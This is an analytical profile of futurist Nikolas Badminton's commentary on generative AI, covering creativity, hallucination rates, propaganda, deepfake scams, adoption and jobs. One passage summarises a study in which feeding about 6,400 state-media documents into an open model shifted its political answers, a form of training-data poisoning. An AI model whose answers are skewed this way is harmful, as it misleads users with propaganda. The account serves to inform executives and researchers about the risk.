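# Nikolas Badminton on ChatGPT and generative AI since late 2022

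## Who is Nikolas Badminton, and where has he written and spoken about AI?

Nikolas Badminton is a Toronto-based futurist. He works as a consultant, author and paid keynote speaker, helping companies and governments think about how the coming decades might affect them. He runs Futurist.com, a website and consultancy, and wrote the business book *Facing Our Futures* (2023). Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he has written and spoken often about artificial intelligence, mostly to executives, trade associations and television viewers.

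Much of this commentary concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. ChatGPT uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the full range of mental tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, and Badminton has called human-level intelligence "a wildly ill-defined term".

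### From a student network to Futurist.com

Badminton traces his interest in AI to Bournemouth University in England, where he studied applied psychology and computing in the mid-1990s. In the spring of 1996, by his account, he trained a single-layer neural network on grammatical phrases, hoping it would learn grammar. A neural network is a program of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the output fits the examples. He says it worked about 60% of the time, which he thought was too low to be useful. The figure means little because he doesn't say what counted as working. If the task was to tell grammatical phrases from ungrammatical ones, random guessing would have scored 50%. His thesis also asked whether grammar truly exists, given slang and emoticons.

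He still tells this story as a credential. In a May 2024 essay he guessed that fewer than 1% of keynote speakers talk about AI with any experience of how hard it is to build, and he included himself in that group. The student network is weak support for this claim. His career supports it better, though that account is also mostly his own. He has been a consultant since 1996 and describes more than 20 years of building data systems and advising on technology. Calum Chace's *Nikolas Badminton* (2023), a write-up of an interview for the London Futurists podcast, adds that his early career centred on the use of data in advertising.

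Badminton moved to Canada in 2008. A timeline in Champions Speakers' *Nikolas Badminton* lists him as North American regional director of Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work, in 2014. That year he also started Dark Futures, a series of evenings where guests give short talks on dangerous or unpleasant scenarios, such as the abuse of surveillance technology. He decided to become a full-time futurist after speaking at a London Futurists event in 2015. He has also recalled that someone else was the first to call him a futurist, and that he added the word to his LinkedIn page as an experiment.

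The speaker biography *Nikolas Badminton keynote speaker* dates the consultancy Futurist.com to 1993 and says he runs it with its founder, Glen Hiemstra. Badminton says he acquired the site in 2021 from Hiemstra, whom he calls a mentor.

His best-known AI credit from before ChatGPT is the eight-part documentary series *The Age of A.I.*, hosted by Robert Downey Jr. Badminton (2023) wrote in a January newsletter, *CEO Futures Briefing*, that he gave "much-needed guidance" to Downey's team and its production partners on the series. Speakers' agencies repeat the credit, usually calling him a "key advisor", but don't describe his advice.

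Details of how he talked about AI in those years are hard to find. Communitech (2016), a technology organisation in Canada, interviewed him for its podcast ahead of its Tech Leadership Conference that May. In the introduction, AI is "a favourite topic" of his, and the interview is billed as a conversation about how it would disrupt the ways people work, learn, live and play. A bolder talk description from 2018, still on Harry Walker Agency's *Nikolas Badminton*, puts AI at the heart of a third industrial revolution and offers audiences a deeper understanding of what the world will look like in 2030. An old biography, ExpertFile's *Nikolas Badminton*, advertises "Predictions for humanity from 2018 to 2030, and beyond".

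He has since rejected that style. In a podcast interview published in May 2023, he said that six or seven years earlier he would have been on stage "spouting the idea of predicting this and predicting that", and that he soon realised it was the wrong way to work. He calls his current work foresight.

### Foresight and the method of *Facing Our Futures*

Strategic foresight is the practice of imagining several possible futures in order to make better decisions now. An introductory booklet from the Singapore Government describes it as a skill people can learn with deliberate practice, and explains that practitioners use the plural "futures" because more than one is possible. Foresight aims to produce plans that would work in several different futures, including bad ones, whereas forecasting aims to predict what will happen.

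Badminton focuses mostly on bad futures because, he argues, executives avoid thinking about failure and so plan only for the future they hope for. According to the notice for *Start with Dystopia*, an online FITC talk, imagining the worst is useful because dystopias "nullify yesterday's logic" and so open people's minds to options they would not otherwise consider. In a post, Badminton (2022) quotes a passage of the book in which he complains that leaders prefer not to see what could go wrong, and that corporations then shift the blame onto the public.

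*Facing Our Futures*, which Bloomsbury published in February 2023, turns this into a procedure. He has called it both a framework and a canvas, always with "positive" and "dystopia" somewhere in the name. Marcella Bremer's *Foresight*, a 2025 article by a consultant who admires the book, gives the order of work, and Badminton's own summary of *Facing Our Futures* fills in what several of the steps involve:

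1. The team picks a focal issue, the question it wants to explore.
2. It writes down principles in opposed pairs. A positive principle might be to judge every solution by human needs. The dystopian partner is to judge it by what the technology can do, with human needs "secondary and inconvenient".
3. It scans for signals, meaning statistics, stories or events that hint at a coming change.
4. It looks for trends among the signals, the directions in which the world already seems to be moving.
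5. It builds scenarios for the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s, good and bad, and asks how people from different backgrounds would fare in each.
6. It turns scenarios into stories or other speculative work, so that executives can feel what living there would be like, and takes what it learns back to its present strategy.

The scenarios usually start with a "what if" sentence. The team names a date and some solutions people have adopted by then, and works out which opportunities and risks follow and which parts of life change.

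The book illustrates all this with an invented farming company, Organization X, which wants to make agriculture resilient in an age of mega-cities. Badminton described a shorter, real example to the London Futurists. His client, a frozen food company, was about to invest in Valencia, in southern Spain. That investment was the focal issue, and the signal was a report that forecast excessive heat in that region and an "apocalypse windfall" for northern Europe, where warming would help growers. The same report thus supplied a dark scenario for southern Spain and a bright one for northern Europe. According to Calum Chace, the company reviewed and revised its investment plans. Nobody has reported whether the new plan did better than the old one would have.

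Reviewers disagreed on whether the method in *Facing Our Futures* is usable. Publishers Weekly's reviewer (2022) counted ten steps, judged the framework "too complicated to be useful", and could not see how the "what if" statements of step seven differed from the hypotheses of step one. Jim Kennedy, a consultant who reviewed the book for theHRDirector, found the tools simple and thought this made the design clever, though he doubted that reading about them would make anyone a skilled facilitator. Badminton has conceded that the framework is "kind of complicated to read through" and easier to draw on a whiteboard.

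A more basic doubt is whether foresight works at all. *Back to the Future* (2023) is a review in TD Magazine, a trade journal for corporate trainers. The reviewer found that Badminton had not done enough to show foresight's value and remained sceptical that anybody can see usefully past five or ten years. Badminton's main evidence is a 2018 study by René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum, which followed firms over eight years. Firms that were well prepared for change were 33% more profitable than the average and had 200% higher growth. This is a correlation, as Badminton's own summary of the book acknowledges. Profitable firms can also afford foresight teams, so the study does not show how much of the difference foresight caused.

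Two ideas from the book carry over to his commentary on AI. He distrusts the people who build the technology, writing that "billionaire technocrats", politicians and investors are "not looking out for us and our futures". He also calls himself a "hope engineer", someone who works through dark possibilities to arrive at a better plan, so his grim scenarios are not necessarily predictions. This makes his record harder to score than a forecaster's, because a "what if" question cannot turn out false. But many of his remarks about AI are flat assertions about jobs or what companies are doing, and those can be checked.

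### What there is to read

Futurist.com is the fullest source. Its posts are informal, mostly short and available in full. They begin in the week of ChatGPT's release and include two long essays from May and June 2024, as well as reading lists for people who have just heard him speak. A full transcript of the May 2023 podcast interview is also available, but the interview is almost entirely about foresight and his career.

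Other podcasts are harder to use because little of their content is available in writing. *Nikolas Badminton on Facing Our Futures* (Danaylov, 2023) is a 90-minute recording accompanied by a list of topics and three favourite quotations, including "Futurism is activism." The written entry for a March 2023 episode of The Janus Oasis (2023) is only a promotional biography. The 2016 Communitech interview has only its introduction in print.

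There is even less of a written record of his television appearances. Badminton appears regularly on the Canadian network CTV, in a slot called Future Friday on the programme *Your Morning*. In January 2023 he discussed AI in law and medicine there with the presenter Anne-Marie Mediwake. The record of that discussion is a title, "Rise of robot doctors and lawyers", and one sentence in his newsletter about AI making strides in both fields. Broadcasters write titles to attract viewers, so it would be unfair to read this one as Badminton's prediction that machines will replace professionals.

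Keynotes are Badminton's main work, but mostly only advertisements for them are public. Badminton's *Future of Artificial Intelligence* advertises a talk on generative AI with three promised lessons, and NSB's *Nikolas Badminton*, from a speakers' agency, lists another called "The A.I. Leader: Create Incredible Productivity, Profit & Growth". Slides are occasionally available. The deck for Badminton's *Facing Our Futures*, a talk to seed testers that shares the book's title, contains statistics, headings and "what if" questions, but not his spoken remarks. Slides are therefore decent evidence of which figures he presents, though poor evidence of how he qualifies them.

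### Whose interest, and whose words

Badminton sells talks on AI, the subject he comments on. PepTalk's booking page, *Nikolas Badminton*, estimates his fee for a local event at $26,000 to $50,000. He told the London Futurists that most of his revenue used to come from keynotes, but that workshops and consulting had grown to 60% of his work by early 2023. Most of his posts end with an invitation to hire him. A reference page on AI that Badminton (2023) prepared for event organisers and speaker agencies includes six invitations to book him. It also credits him with work for over 400 organisations near the top and over 300 near the bottom, which suggests that these biographies aren't checked closely.

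None of this makes him wrong, and it doesn't push him only toward excitement or only toward caution. A speaker can sell excitement about AI to one client and a warning about hype to the next. He often promotes AI on his keynote pages and often warns about hype in his 2024 essays, and both have a contact link at the bottom. He may well be right when he writes that most AI speakers are shallow, but those speakers are also his competitors.

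The other difficulty is authorship. Several of the early posts carry his name and contain few of his words:

- *The Future of Humanity in 2023* (2022), posted on the day ChatGPT came out, is the work of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Badminton wrote the introduction and a closing note. He and his colleagues spent about 45 minutes on the topics and the prompt, and left the result mostly unedited.
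- A poem that Badminton (2022) put up on 5 December, about GPT-3 taking over the world, is ChatGPT's apart from two introductory sentences.
- Badminton's *Generative AI will change the world* (2022) is easier to handle, because he split it under two headings, one for the machine's text and one for his reply.
- Badminton (2023), in *ChatGPT Discusses the Risks of Large language AI Models in Journalism*, added a few lines of criticism beneath a long machine-written article. The title credits ChatGPT and the warning at the end credits GPT-3.

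Badminton wrote little of the GPT-3 predictions himself, but according to that last post, they were the most popular article on Futurist.com in the previous 12 months.

Text borrowed from other people causes the same problem. The January 2023 newsletter collects passages from NPR, Reuters and other outlets, each with a link. One item opens "I asked Chat GPT to write a song in the style of Nick Cave". The "I" is a fan who had written to the songwriter's website, but someone skimming the newsletter would take it for Badminton. The AI reference page could mislead in a similar way, since it refers readers to researchers who disagree sharply with one another, and he notes there that their opinions are not necessarily his. A sentence on Futurist.com is evidence of his views only where he is plainly the one speaking, and only a few hundred words from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release meet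 that standard.

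## What does he say generative AI does to creativity and to the truth of information?

Badminton first complained that ChatGPT's writing was dull, and only later asked whether it was true. ChatGPT itself wrote some of the warnings about fake news on his site.

### Two experiments in December 2022

His first published experiment with ChatGPT was the poem of 5 December 2022. In its four verses, GPT-3 seizes control, people fear it, and everyone ends up in "a world of peace and prosperity". He didn't comment on the poem, so it doesn't show what he thinks about an AI takeover.

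Three days later he did comment. For *Generative AI will change the world*, he had ChatGPT write an article on the top ten reasons for the title's claim. The list starts with new content (music, art, websites, whole films), then covers automation, personalisation, better predictions and better search results, among other things, and ends with innovation.

Badminton replied that this was "really good if you have lower standards for divergent and creative thought". He said it was average and homogeneous because large language models process what is already out in the world, which makes them terrible at speculating about what comes next beyond "more of the same, just faster and better". He compared the result to an automated "techbro startup CEO".

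He also objected that the ten reasons were technical solutions to technical problems. They left out community, social cohesion, mental health and personal growth, and he attributed this to a lack of empathy for "joy and struggle". He still saw a use for ChatGPT as a "primer and sandpit" for playing with old and obvious ideas, as long as people supplied the heart and soul. He added that technology had never replaced humans wholesale.

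The list deserves most of this criticism, and its first and last reasons are nearly the same. But a single short prompt is a poor test of a model. Badminton got the reasons he asked for, but he never asked about mental health or community, so we can't tell from his experiment whether the model was unable to write about struggle or just wasn't asked to.

He also didn't challenge the two worst items. Reason four is that generative AI can reduce human bias, though these models learn from human writing. Reason eight, that unpredictable content will make it harder for hackers to guess passwords, is confused. His reply mentions bias only in passing. In 2022 he was judging how imaginative the AI's output was, and he hardly looked at its accuracy.

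### Has AI stayed with "more of the same"?

This kind of AI can now produce more than "more of the same." *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose computer programs, an automatic checker scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. One problem it was given was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the system found an arrangement of 593, one more than anyone had managed before, so no model could have copied it from its training text.

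Badminton's explanation is still partly right. The language models inside AlphaEvolve had learned from existing material, as human mathematicians do, but the system used it to produce something new.

His complaint has held up much better for open-ended writing, the kind he was reading. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer to study how much the replies of different language models resemble one another. One test asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from rival companies also produced strikingly similar text. These findings support the word "homogeneity", which Badminton chose after reading a single list. The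 models tested are now more than a year old, though, so the study can't settle how the newest ones write.

The two results are compatible. A computer can check whether the spheres in an arrangement overlap, so a system can try many unusual approaches and discard the failures. No comparable check exists for an essay on how AI will change the world. A futurist's question about 2050 is like the essay, the kind of task where originality is hardest to check and the models have looked weakest.

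### Using the machine as a mirror

Badminton later used these tools in his own work, though he was not very enthusiastic about their prose. In an interview with another futurist, Ross Dawson, transcribed on podcast.show, he described how he used them. He said he wrote *Facing Our Futures* without help from generative AI, and that his contract for the next book allows very little.

When he develops scenarios, he asks ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the world cancelled its green initiatives and burned as much fossil fuel as it could. He reads the answer, then asks the model to extend the scenario to 2050. He calls the systems a "mirror" because their answers are generally what he expected.

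Claude and ChatGPT seemed to Badminton to have "been drinking from the same fountain". He had noticed, as a user, the similarity between rival models that Jiang and colleagues measured. When he asked about a year 2100 without clean energy, those two gave him cold lists, but Gemini wrote a story in which Big Oil was "whispering sweet nothings of energy independence". He loved this and called Gemini the unsung hero. This is weak evidence for ranking the models, since he was playing around with basic versions and whispered sweet nothings are a familiar image.

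Badminton got far more from AI-generated images than from ChatGPT's text. He had written three science-fiction stories for a client, involving airports and a concert, and a friend, Ray Lebre, was illustrating moments from them with the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The client got the work faster and for less money but had to give up full control over the details. Badminton thought the odd details were the best part, because people would argue about them. He used ChatGPT in Minneapolis airport one morning to get past writer's block on the third story, which he admitted wasn't particularly exciting.

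This complicates his 2022 explanation. Image generators also learn from existing work, so if that alone made a system's output average, their pictures should have been average too. He doesn't discuss this. Perhaps the difference is partly in how people see mistakes, which can look mysterious in a picture but usually just look wrong in a paragraph.

Elsewhere in the interview he describes modest but real uses for text models. They help him write the long version of an idea so that he can find the short one, and they show him missing links between fields he wants to connect. Then he moves to other methods, because "you can't always trust that all of those studies exist". By November 2026 the home page of his site, *Shift from hype to hope*, was advertising *The Hope Engineer's Playbook*, a book that includes ways of working with generative AI "to sharpen inquiry". This advertising copy is warmer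 than "sandpit", but it still presents generative AI as a tool to help a person ask questions.

### Warnings about fake news, and who wrote them

The post of 12 January 2023 on AI in journalism is the one most likely to mislead anybody looking for his opinions, because a language model generated the warnings and remedies in its long middle part. The warnings are that language models could produce false stories that readers can't easily tell from real news, that text tailored to particular audiences could sway public opinion, that cheap machine-written news could put journalists out of work, and that biases could slip into the copy. The remedies are regulation, detection tools and work on reducing bias.

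In his own lines underneath, Badminton wrote that he was bothered by "how uncreative it is". He saw no original thinking about how newsrooms would change, which new kinds of content would emerge or what would happen to the craft of journalism. He attributed this to prompts, arguing that even those written by experts introduce restriction and bias. He didn't dispute the warnings about fake news, so he presumably had no objection to them, but he didn't expand on them either.

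His point about prompts is sound, since a model asked for risks will produce risks. But it leaves out the larger source of bias, the text a model learned from, which he addressed three years later.

The newsletter of 30 January 2023 is even weaker evidence, because it mostly shows what Badminton thought executives should read. He linked to Nick Cave's reply to the fan who had sent the songwriter a ChatGPT imitation of his lyrics. Cave hated it and argued that songs come out of suffering and that data can't suffer. This is close to Badminton's own line about joy and struggle, though Badminton added no comment. He also linked to a report that workers in Kenya who labelled data for ChatGPT earned very little and had to handle graphic sexual content so that the chatbot would avoid hateful and violent text. A third item was about BuzzFeed, whose shares more than doubled in a day on reports of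 a deal with Meta and plans to use OpenAI's technology for its content. The selection suggests he saw both harm to people and a market craze, but it isn't enough to establish his position.

In April 2024 he described a broader worry in his own words on a Euronews podcast. He rejects the theory that the universe is a computer program, although *Is a simulation wrapping around us?*, Rodriguez Martinez and Goodwin's article on the episode, has a headline that makes him sound like a believer. He claims that screens and digital experiences, such as 3D billboards, drone displays and the phone game Pokémon Go, are wrapping around ordinary life, and he thinks a "human revolution" has to be part of this. None of his examples needs generative AI, so the interview has little bearing on whether people can trust a model's output.

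His clearest early warning in his own voice is in his May 2024 essay, where he cautions companies against building "derivative, and sometimes wholly incorrect" responses into their work. Later, looking "from a dystopian lens", he lists "model poisoning, misinformation factories" and millions of wasted dollars. Model poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with it or its training data. This isn't quite a forecast, because he doesn't say who would run the factories or how they would work, and he uses dystopias as prompts for planning. Still, his warnings about models that get things wrong and people who use them to deceive are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

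### What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a "hallucination rate" from a test called AA-Omniscience. The rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

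The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrong, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on 10 of the other 20 has a rate of 50%, though only 10 of its 100 responses are false. A model that gets only 40 right and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 60 has a rate of 10%. A user therefore also needs to know how often the model is right.

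Badminton's remark about studies that may not exist describes this kind of made-up answer, and his advice to be careful is sound. But how careful a company needs to be depends on how often its model gives a correct answer and how readily it makes one up when it lacks the correct answer. General warnings about "AI" don't help the company choose a model.

### Propaganda and scams

Deliberate deception is harder to measure. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026), a briefing from a security research organisation, describes something close to Badminton's misinformation factories, with governments and other groups using AI to mass-produce synthetic content, spread it through automated accounts and manipulate the algorithms that choose what people see online. By this account, his warning about the production of misinformation has come true, but the volume of such material doesn't show how many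 people believed something false as a result.

In May 2026, Badminton summarised for executives a more precise account of how propaganda could reach a chatbot's users. It came from *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in Nature by Waight, Yang, Yuan and colleagues. The findings below are the researchers', and the advice to companies is his.

The researchers searched a large public collection of training data for text from Chinese state-coordinated media. They matched about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, and the share reached 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. They then trained an open model, Llama-2-13B, on additional state media documents. With as few as 6,400 of them, its Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time.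 They also put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English, and human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons.

UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* stresses that the influence is indirect, because governments shape the online media that models learn from. A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries. In those with less press freedom, models gave answers more favorable to the regime when users wrote in the local language. This is a correlation, but the training experiment makes a causal reading plausible.

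Badminton concludes too quickly that the cost of influence is "shockingly low" because a small team could produce 6,400 documents. The researchers fed those documents into a model they controlled. A propagandist would have to publish on the open web, get past a company's filters and compete with everything else in the training data, and the experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take. His practical advice is better. He suggests asking the same political question in several languages and treating any difference in the answers as a signal. For important work, he wants companies to have the model answer from documents they have vetted themselves.

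Vetting matters because chatbots also cite state media. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses, even to some questions worded to produce answers unfavourable to US adversaries. FDD's category is broad. Its top sources include Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster, alongside Pravda and China Daily, and citing any of them doesn't make an answer false. The Soufan Center claims more narrowly that models "occasionally" link directly to material verifiably part of a foreign information operation. The problem is real on either account, but its size depends heavily on what the analyst counts.

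In the title of an instalment of his 2026 series for chief executives, Badminton also says that AI has "turbocharged" social engineering, the practice of tricking people into handing over money or access. Fortune's *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (2026) offers some support. It reports that the number of deepfakes (convincing AI fakes of real people) rose from 500,000 in 2023 to over eight million in 2025, and that voice-cloning fraud rose 680% in one year. The deepfake figure doesn't measure successful scams. In Fortune's main example, criminals cloned the voice of an advertising company's chief executive from YouTube footage and used it on a fake call to ask a senior colleague to fund a new venture. The colleague refused, and the company lost nothing.

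## What does he tell companies about AI hype, adoption and jobs?

Badminton gave his fullest advice to companies about AI in a post on 4 May 2024. He told them to try tools like ChatGPT but to be very careful about relying on them, because new technology is "great to play with and dangerous to bet the farm on". He wrote the post for people who might hire a speaker, and in much of it he explains why they should distrust other speakers.

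He drew partly on his own audiences. He reported that everyone in them had heard of ChatGPT and that typically 30% had used it at work. The figure is rough, because people who attend a talk about the future aren't typical workers, and some may not want to raise a hand in front of their boss.

### A test for AI experts

Badminton complained that every keynote speaker he sees claims to be able to explain AI, when by his guess fewer than 1% talk from experience about how hard the work is. He mocked the stock line that AI won't take your job but someone using AI will, and he compared the excitement to earlier crazes for cryptocurrency and the metaverse. He suggested that event organisers ask any speaker to do three things:

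- Explain in detail, with examples, how an organisation creates, collects, transforms and prepares its data.
- Outline how to build, train and test machine-learning models, and how to judge them on uses that bring in revenue or save a lot of money.
- Explain how to decide whether an organisation, and the world around it, can trust these systems.

These questions would expose a speaker who knows only how to write prompts. But they are more useful to a company that trains models on its own data, the kind of work Badminton did for 20 years, than to one that pays to use ChatGPT. OpenAI has already gathered the data and trained the model, so a company using ChatGPT mostly needs to know how to test it on its own work and who will check the results.

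Badminton added that he could answer all three, but that doing so would take a PhD thesis rather than a keynote. That makes the test hard to use on anyone, including him.

### The "broken" narratives

The post then rejects three popular stories about AI. One, discussed below, is that AI will destroy millions of jobs.

Another is that AI will entirely change whichever industry the speaker is addressing. Badminton replied that AI is one tool among an organisation's capabilities, "not a colonization of that". He pointed to failed pizza robots and to chatbots and avatars that unsettle people by being almost human. Those failures show that investors fund bad ideas, but they are weak evidence about whether an industry will look very different in 20 years. He has made similar claims himself. To promote an earlier keynote on generative AI, he wrote that "everything changes from this point forward"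 and repeated a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, though he added that people would train the machines and work with them.

He also rejected the claim that everyone is already adopting AI and that a company that waits will miss out. In his experience, large organisations had looked at the tools and were worried about tampered models, hallucinations and extra work, and they were spending money on groundwork first. He advised companies to "build your own to build trust in your capability". He didn't say whether he meant the model itself or the data systems around it, which differ greatly in cost.

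He considered accountability the biggest problem. Nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at its output, so he asked who is responsible when the output is wrong. He said companies needed new procedures to check quickly generated work for copyright problems, "lies and formulaic grammar".

He admired small uses of AI, such as disease diagnosis, the analysis of escape routes and slight improvements to critical parts. He liked that each had a narrow purpose and years of development behind it. This is sensible advice about where to start, but he was mostly praising AI that isn't generative, since a system that spots disease in a scan doesn't need to generate text.

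### Does technology destroy jobs?

Badminton does not believe that AI will destroy millions of jobs. He argued that replacing everybody would take "infinite tokens and limitless compute and energy" (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes), as well as data preparation on a scale he considers nearly impossible. He also argued that no technology in 300 years of industrial change has destroyed jobs overall, and that progress has increased their number. He had said much the same in December 2022.

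His argument about compute counts against full automation, but he set out to reject the weaker claim that millions of jobs will disappear. That could happen without anything close to full automation. About 160 million people work in the United States, so a loss of 2% would be over three million jobs.

The historical argument is better, but it is about the total number of jobs. Suppose AI removes 100 call-centre jobs in Glasgow while a building boom creates 150 jobs for electricians in Texas. Employment rises by 50, but 100 people in Glasgow still need work. Badminton partly saw this. He expected bosses to fire people "due to A.I." and told readers to look up Ned Ludd, the legendary figure in whose name English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. Their case counts against his reassurance, because a skilled worker whose trade had collapsed in 1812 was not helped by Britain having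 far more jobs a century later.

Total employment may also behave differently this time. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or lifting, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new work too, there may be less for people to move to. The change could also be faster. The move out of farming took generations, and much of it happened as children took up different work from their parents, whereas a company can switch on new software for all its offices in a week. But people have predicted mass unemployment from machines many times and been wrong. Badminton's claim is a reasonable starting assumption about total employment over several decades, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to a particular occupation in the next five years.

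Business leaders have made much gloomier forecasts since he wrote, though these aren't evidence that the job losses have started. A commentary in Fortune (2026) listed several, including a Boston Consulting Group report that 10–15% of existing jobs could go as soon as 2031. Badminton could still be right if that happened, because the figure leaves out jobs created. The commentary also cites a prediction by Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, that AI will make unemployment rise "by up to 30%" within two to five years. If unemployment started at 4%, that could mean a rise to 5.2%, or to 34% if he meant percentage points.

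### Call centres and young workers

Call centres are a good place to look for such losses, because chatbots can already do part of the work. On a podcast in July 2026, Badminton's interviewer described a company that had used AI to do the work of about 700 customer service agents. This saved money, but customers became less satisfied when their problems were complicated or emotional. Badminton replied that he used to give agents software that suggested the next step and showed what the customer had last bought, and that this "completely changed the conversation". He argued that replacing the agents with an LLM would be expensive and would feel like "chatting to a zombie". He may well be right about the service, but a company can still cut the jobs if it decides that worse service is worth the saving.

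The strongest evidence against an easy reading of his 2024 view comes from a study he recommended to chief executives in March 2026. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% after late 2022, while employment of older workers rose by 6–9%. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

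The study's headline figure, a 16% fall, is larger because it is relative. It compares young workers in exposed jobs with those in less exposed jobs, after allowing for whatever was happening at each firm, so a company cutting staff across the board can't produce the result. The researchers found the same pattern after leaving out technology firms and computing occupations, which makes the end of the software hiring boom a less likely explanation. The study is not an experiment, and something else could have hit junior staff in exposed occupations at the same time. But as one would expect if AI were a cause, the losses were concentrated where AI does the task for the worker, while employment held steady or grew where AI helps the worker do it.

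The researchers suggest that AI replaces "codified" knowledge, the rules and book-learning that beginners bring, more easily than the judgement people acquire on the job. Badminton writes that a company that hires no juniors will later have too few experienced people, will pay more for the ones it can find, and may end up with nobody able to check the AI's work. He recommends using AI to make a 23-year-old as useful as a 30-year-old associate.

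Some employers seem to share this worry. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, reports that IBM plans to increase entry-level hiring substantially and that Reddit's chief executive wants to "go heavy" on new graduates because they are "AI native". PwC, which had partly cut such hiring, has recommitted to it in about 20% of its offices. These are mostly announcements, so they don't yet offset a fall measured in payroll records.

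In the March post, Badminton revises what he said in 2024, though he doesn't present it as a change of mind. He had dismissed the erosion of the white-collar workforce with "I just don't buy this", but he now told executives to act, saying it had reached the youngest workers. Four months later, he said on the podcast that companies were neither reducing employment nor becoming more productive with these tools. The two statements are compatible if he was referring to total staff numbers on the podcast, but he didn't explain.

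### From caution to "incredible productivity"

His keynotes changed more obviously. In October 2025 he was advertising "The AI Leader: Create Incredible Productivity, Profit & Growth", a talk for executives on how to "supercharge" an organisation with "deeply integrated AI". The talk covers how AI is revolutionising industries, which is close to the story he had called broken 17 months earlier. He still shows some caution. He offers to look "beyond the hype" in the talk, and his home page adds "If only it was so easy" after a long sentence about growth, delighted customers and solving the world's greatest challenges.

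His comments in conversation fit the title badly. On the July podcast he said that productivity figures "aren't actually changing at all". He told leaders there is "no magic dust" and that bringing in AI is a transformation project, as slow and painful as installing any other large business system, which could take five or ten years to do well. He also cited a study in which the people who gained most used AI for only 7–10% of their working time. He said just 3% of the workforce did this, while everyone else put every piece of work "through the sausage machine" and burned out. He didn't name the study, and his summary doesn't account for people who hardly use AI. In 2024 he had said companies weren't rushing in, but by 2026 he was saying they used it too much.

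A study he summarised that same month gives a more careful picture of adoption. René Rohrbeck, whose earlier work on foresight and profits he often cites, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt compared two rounds of a planning exercise at Siemens Professional Education, one without AI in 2023 and one with AI in 2025. The time needed to draft a profile of one trend fell from about 3.5 hours to 1.25. The team analysed 16 outside reports instead of three and came up with eight priority initiatives instead of four. The whole exercise took as long as before, because Siemens ties it to its annual planning, and spending on outside advice and tools rose moderately. This is a single case, Szuppa works for the organisation, and eight initiatives aren't necessarily better than four. But it shows that individual tasks can get much faster without shortening the whole exercise, so a manager who looks only at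 the calendar would miss the gain.

It also helped Badminton answer his own question about accountability. The Siemens staff chose every source by hand before any AI read it, which a company can do without building its own model. But they had no systematic way to trace an AI-written statement to its source passage, so a reviewer could approve a claim without knowing its origin. The researchers warned that putting a person "in the loop" can protect a system from challenge without making anybody responsible. Badminton's advice is far more usable than asking who is ultimately responsible. He advises companies to put in writing which decisions people may not hand over, who signs them off and what evidence must come with a recommendation.

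Badminton's *The Hope Engineer's Playbook* came out on 23 September 2026. Its seven chapters are built around a three-stage cycle of Explore, Empower and Execute. The publisher says that working with generative AI can "accelerate hopeful futures exploration", but makes no promises about jobs or profits. Badminton has called the book "wildly optimistic", with "no darkness in the thinking", a big change from the dystopias of *Facing Our Futures*. He explained that people need hope and stamina to get through hard times. The warmer tone of his recent work on AI may therefore come as much from this general turn towards hope as from anything he has learned about the technology.

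### Are the tools still unproven?

In the 2024 post, Badminton called AI tools "early and wholly unproven systems". This fairly described chatbots in many workplaces then, but it is out of date for work that a computer can check, as AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics shows. For other work, people still have to judge the results. At Siemens, staff accepted the AI's output only after experts had debated it.

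His advice to be careful with AI has aged better than his description of it. The Siemens researchers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on 758 consultants. Those who used AI did better on tasks within its abilities and worse on tasks beyond them, and people can't easily tell which tasks are which. So his 2026 series for chief executives is timely in warning about complacency in "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software with little checking. Another instalment is about what to do "when the software is the worker". He concedes a good deal with that phrase, since in 2024 he insisted that AI was a tool in an occupation and would not take it over.

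### Selling what he criticises

Badminton has continued to sell AI keynotes since he attacked those of other speakers. The speakers' bureau BigSpeak still offers his talk "The AI Leader" and lists his fee for U.S. events as $20,001 to $30,000. A buyer could reasonably ask how a talk that promises "incredible productivity" differs from the ones he complains about.

He cites some 30 years of experience, with "the mental scars to show for it". He has installed customer databases in large companies, so he knows why such projects run late and why staff resist them, and his remarks on these subjects are his most convincing. His experience qualifies him less to judge what the newest models can do, because most of it came before them. He also promises more than 100 hours of research for each keynote, which is probably more useful than the 30 years to an audience that wants to know what AI can do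 this year.

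## Does he think AI could become uncontrollable or cause a catastrophe?

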